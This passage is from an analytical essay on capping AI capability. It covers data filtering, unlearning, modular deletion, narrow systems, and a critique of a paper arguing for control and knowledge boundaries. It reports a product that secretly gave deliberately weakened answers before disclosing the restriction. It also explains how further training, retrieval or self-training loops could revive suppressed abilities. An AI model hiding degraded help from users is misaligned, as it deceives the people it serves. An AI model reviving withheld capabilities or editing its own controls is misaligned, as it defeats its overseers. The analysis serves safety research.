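Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger ones. Still, a factor of 7,000 counts as a delay under the better-methods test. If efficiency rose sixfold a year and medical ability benefited as much as other abilities, a filtered model would match today's unfiltered one after about five years. With document filtering, it would take less than two years. Better methods may also help a model learn more from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments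 in English documents.

Some companies already filter their models' training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining. The developer collects examples of the unwanted knowledge and of knowledge to keep, then trains the model to do badly on the unwanted examples while preserving its behaviour on the others. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that the unwanted examples produce. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as filtering until someone trained the model further.

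The knowledge can return quickly. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the effects of existing techniques. The training text doesn't have to concern the removed subject. When they trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A developer who makes a model unlearn a subject and then keeps improving the model for ordinary reasons could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

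In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness even in an idealised case. They trained a model to match the outputs of one that had never been trained on the unwanted material. A few steps of further training restored the old ability, which showed that matching the outputs had not erased the knowledge from the weights.

Distillation worked better than the other way of copying. The researchers trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one, and it picked up the wanted abilities but not the suppressed ones. The new model had never contained the hidden knowledge, so further training had nothing to revive. In a variant called UNDO, they added noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used models with at most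 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of adversarial training, so it is much weaker evidence of durability than their own.

Distillation matters for self-improvement because models often help to train their successors. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* found that a teacher model can also pass on strengths through its answers to questions about other subjects. The two results are compatible if a student learns the abilities that show in the teacher's answers. After unlearning, a teacher's answers show little of the suppressed ability, but if further training has revived that ability, the next generation might inherit it.

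Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a compromise between filtering and unlearning that AE Studio developed with the company. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module learns from the text. Deleting the module afterwards removes the model's knowledge of the subject about as well as filtering does.

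This worked in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the difference between having a module on and off grew with size. Deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as knowledge filtered out of the training data. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, so a company could offer virology capabilities to a vetted laboratory and withhold them from everyone else. This flexibility is a drawback for a ceiling on AI research, because the company itself would control the module and would gain most from turning it on. Filtering does somewhat better on the incentive test because restoring a filtered subject takes new training.

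### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works on precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents. General tendencies are harder to remove. For example, filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it.

Skills such as programming and designing experiments are harder to withhold by filtering training data than facts such as a particular measurement, which a model usually can't work out by reasoning. A model can learn to debug from corrected code without ever reading a debugging guide, and training on mathematics can improve its coding too. To withhold such a skill by filtering, a developer would have to remove much of the text that makes the model useful.

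While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* puts the model's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, though it was more capable overall. Anthropic's efforts may explain why cyber ability stayed roughly level in this release, but there could be another cause.

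Anthropic intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. Quartz (2026) reports a test in which models look for flaws in software and then try to exploit them. Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, almost the same as the 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. But it produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

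Finding a flaw takes much the same careful reading of code as ordinary programming, so it makes sense that this skill improved along with the rest. Exploiting the flaw seems to require more specialised skill. Opus 5 beat every other model on one demanding software benchmark, so weak programming probably doesn't explain the gap. But the two models differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from leaving out cyber training.

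If AI research divides in a similar way, leaving it out of training would do little to limit a system's engineering ability. It might limit research judgement more, as long as the system didn't gain that judgement from general training and practice on other problems.

### Narrow and non-agentic systems

A developer could also avoid building a general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes a collection of AI services that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service, for example, would not need to learn chemistry. But Drexler expects AI development to become automated, with services helping to build better services. His design limits each service without putting a ceiling on what the whole collection can produce.

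Narrow systems can also be hard to make. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that a network sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill, because the skill depended on simpler ones. Skills often weren't confined to separate parts of the network, so a developer couldn't cut a narrow system out of a general one just by keeping the parts for one skill and deleting the rest. The researchers tried to separate the skills better by training the wanted ones into parts they could keep while making the network unlearn the unwanted ones.

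In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose restricting an AI system's agency. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty, but it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. They want it to speed up scientific research and to check the actions of AI agents.

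Withholding agency might remove some of the danger of a system pursuing its own aims, but it does not put a ceiling on capability. A researcher could ask the system which of ten experiments is most likely to improve a model, run that experiment and return with the result. A programmer could automate the exchange with a loop and some tools, much as developers turn a bare language model into an agent. Keeping the whole arrangement non-agentic would therefore require controlling how people use the system's answers.

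### An attempt to withhold help with AI research

Anthropic tried to restrict help with AI research when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests likely to accelerate frontier AI development, such as building a pretraining pipeline or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user receives a notice.

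The restriction was secret at first. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 would still answer, but with interventions that made it less effective, and that Anthropic expected these to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. Anthropic made the restriction visible within two days of the release.

The restriction on Fable 5 kept users from using an ability that the model still had. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic's staff used in their own work. Anthropic said it was concerned about accelerating other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction leaves Anthropic free to use the full model to build its successor.

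The restriction may not have withheld much for long, even from outsiders. Anthropic later judged Opus 5's AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5. If flagged requests continued to go to the latest Opus model, users would have received help from a model about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.

Blocking access also hinders legitimate work, which creates pressure to loosen the block. Fable 5 sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company is committed to fixing this through trusted access. A similar block on AI research inside the company would hinder its own staff.

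The filtering experiments described above targeted weapons, medicine and other sensitive subjects, not AI research as a whole. Chen, Tucker and colleagues come closest by suggesting the removal of papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people or sabotage their work. A developer could go further and remove papers on training methods, code for large training runs and material on chip design.

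Epoch AI's test gives some reason to think this would have an effect, since the models that had probably seen the paper on the human training method did better than those that hadn't. But the models that did better were also newer and may have been stronger in other ways. Either way, a researcher could give the paper to a model that hadn't read it.

### Systems that can look things up, experiment and retrain

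O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about a subject filtered out of their training data when given the missing material. They wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passages, but no defence withstood further training combined with access to the passages.

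A company could train a model without dangerous facts and give only trusted users a database that contains them. For a self-improving system with access to the web, filtering the training data is not enough.

A self-training loop can also revive an ability that unlearning has suppressed. Suppose unlearning reduces a model's success rate at some task from 50% to 0.1%. If a verifier multiplied the odds of success by 4.5 each round, as in the earlier example, five rounds would raise the rate to about 65%. The loop would need enough attempts to find the first successes, since only about one attempt in a thousand would succeed at first.

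Missing facts are harder to recover this way. A model that has to guess an arbitrary ten-digit number will succeed on average once in ten billion attempts, so the loop would almost never find a right answer to learn from. The verifier would also need to know the number or be able to measure it. A system that trains in isolation can therefore remain without a withheld fact, even if it could regain a withheld skill by practising on suitable tasks. This protection is weaker if the system can run experiments, because it can then discover facts that nobody told it.

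To keep a capability low while a system continues to learn, its developer would have to do the following:

- filter every new set of training text, including text the system writes itself;
- control what the system can search and which experiments it can run;
- decide when it may retrain itself or train another model;
- test again after each change, because an ability can return through unrelated training.

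Like any other built-in limit, these controls have to be kept where the system can't edit them. They are also very hard to combine with automated AI research, which consists largely of reading papers, running experiments and training models. A system without permission to do these things would have trouble doing AI research whatever it knew, while a system with permission could recover much of the missing knowledge as it worked.

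### The case for limiting knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that permissions and access to knowledge should be the main targets of regulation. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, defines intelligence as skill at choosing which ideas to test when knowledge and compute are equal. Control means the actions a system can take with its tools, permissions and physical access. With each quantity scaled from 0 to 1, he represents a system's real-world competence as

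competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. The three terms stand for discovering something new, following known procedures, and using power directly without much understanding. If control is zero, so is competence.

The formula partly builds in the conclusion that control matters most. When intelligence, knowledge and control are all 1, competence is 3. Halving intelligence alone lowers it to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2, and halving control to 1.5. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so these numbers are not evidence for that conclusion.

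He also simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. Each agent faces 100 possible discoveries, and some become testable only after others succeed. In the harder scenarios, 900 useless ideas are mixed in with them. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available ideas would help, its chance of picking a helpful one is

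β + (1 − β) × r

With r at 5%, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a helpful idea 90.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for an agent with a β of 0.1. The first agent is therefore 6.2 times as fast. As helpful ideas become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and it can't exceed that for a fixed pool of ideas.

A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, Luuk made ten important discoveries require approval, which multiplied the time they took by 20 in the digital scenario and 5 in the physical one. He ran each case 100 times and measured the average time until an agent had no more progress to make:

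| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Advantage of higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Waiting for approvals slowed the more intelligent digital agent 4.9-fold and the less intelligent one only 1.6-fold. An efficient agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission takes up a larger share of its total time. Luuk therefore recommends giving AI systems as few permissions as possible and requiring independent people or physical keys for critical actions. He would also keep critical knowledge out of the systems' training data and search tools.

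The same table shows that, in this model, limiting intelligence slows the agents even more than requiring approvals does. Without approvals, reducing β from 0.9 to 0.1 slows the digital agent 8.6-fold and the physical agent 8.9-fold. Adding approvals at β = 0.9 slows them 4.9-fold and 1.9-fold, respectively. The exact comparison depends on the approval times Luuk chose, but it doesn't support putting control first.

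Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but argues that if a system improves quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly, the other boundaries also have time to work. This is a fair objection to intervening late, but it is less persuasive against a ceiling that developers set before building the system, since his own boundaries also have to be in place beforehand. He adds that a limited system is less useful and that someone else could build a better one, which weakens developers' incentive to limit theirs.

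The simulation offers less support for knowledge boundaries. In the digital scenario without approvals, the more intelligent agent started with 10% of the knowledge and finished in 10.5 units of time. In another scenario with equally fast tests, it started with 70% and took 13.1. The scenarios differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that starting with less knowledge helps. Luuk reports a more closely matched comparison in which agents with less knowledge took longer, but he did not publish the figures, and those agents also ended at different levels.

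The model also leaves out much of what AI research involves. An agent can't use what it learned from one test to judge another idea, and it can't invent a faster way to test. In the main scenarios, agents of every intelligence level end up with about the same capability, so the boundaries only change how long they take to reach it. The simulation therefore gives no evidence that the boundaries would put a ceiling on capability.

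Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest in purely digital settings, where tests are fast. Much AI research is digital, but a large training run can take weeks and needs chips that someone else can control. Requiring approval for such runs would fit his recommendations well. It would do less to limit small experiments, since an agent could run hundreds of them.

His case for knowledge boundaries is therefore strongest where the danger depends on a few specialised facts that take slow physical experiments to rediscover, as with some weapons. It is weak for AI research, because a model can learn the skills from ordinary programming and many of the missing facts from quick tests on a computer. Restricting access to training runs, model weights and computing power is more promising because it doesn't depend on keeping the system ignorant. But a company that uses AI for its research has to give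 the system some of that access, and any further access could help the company build its next model sooner.
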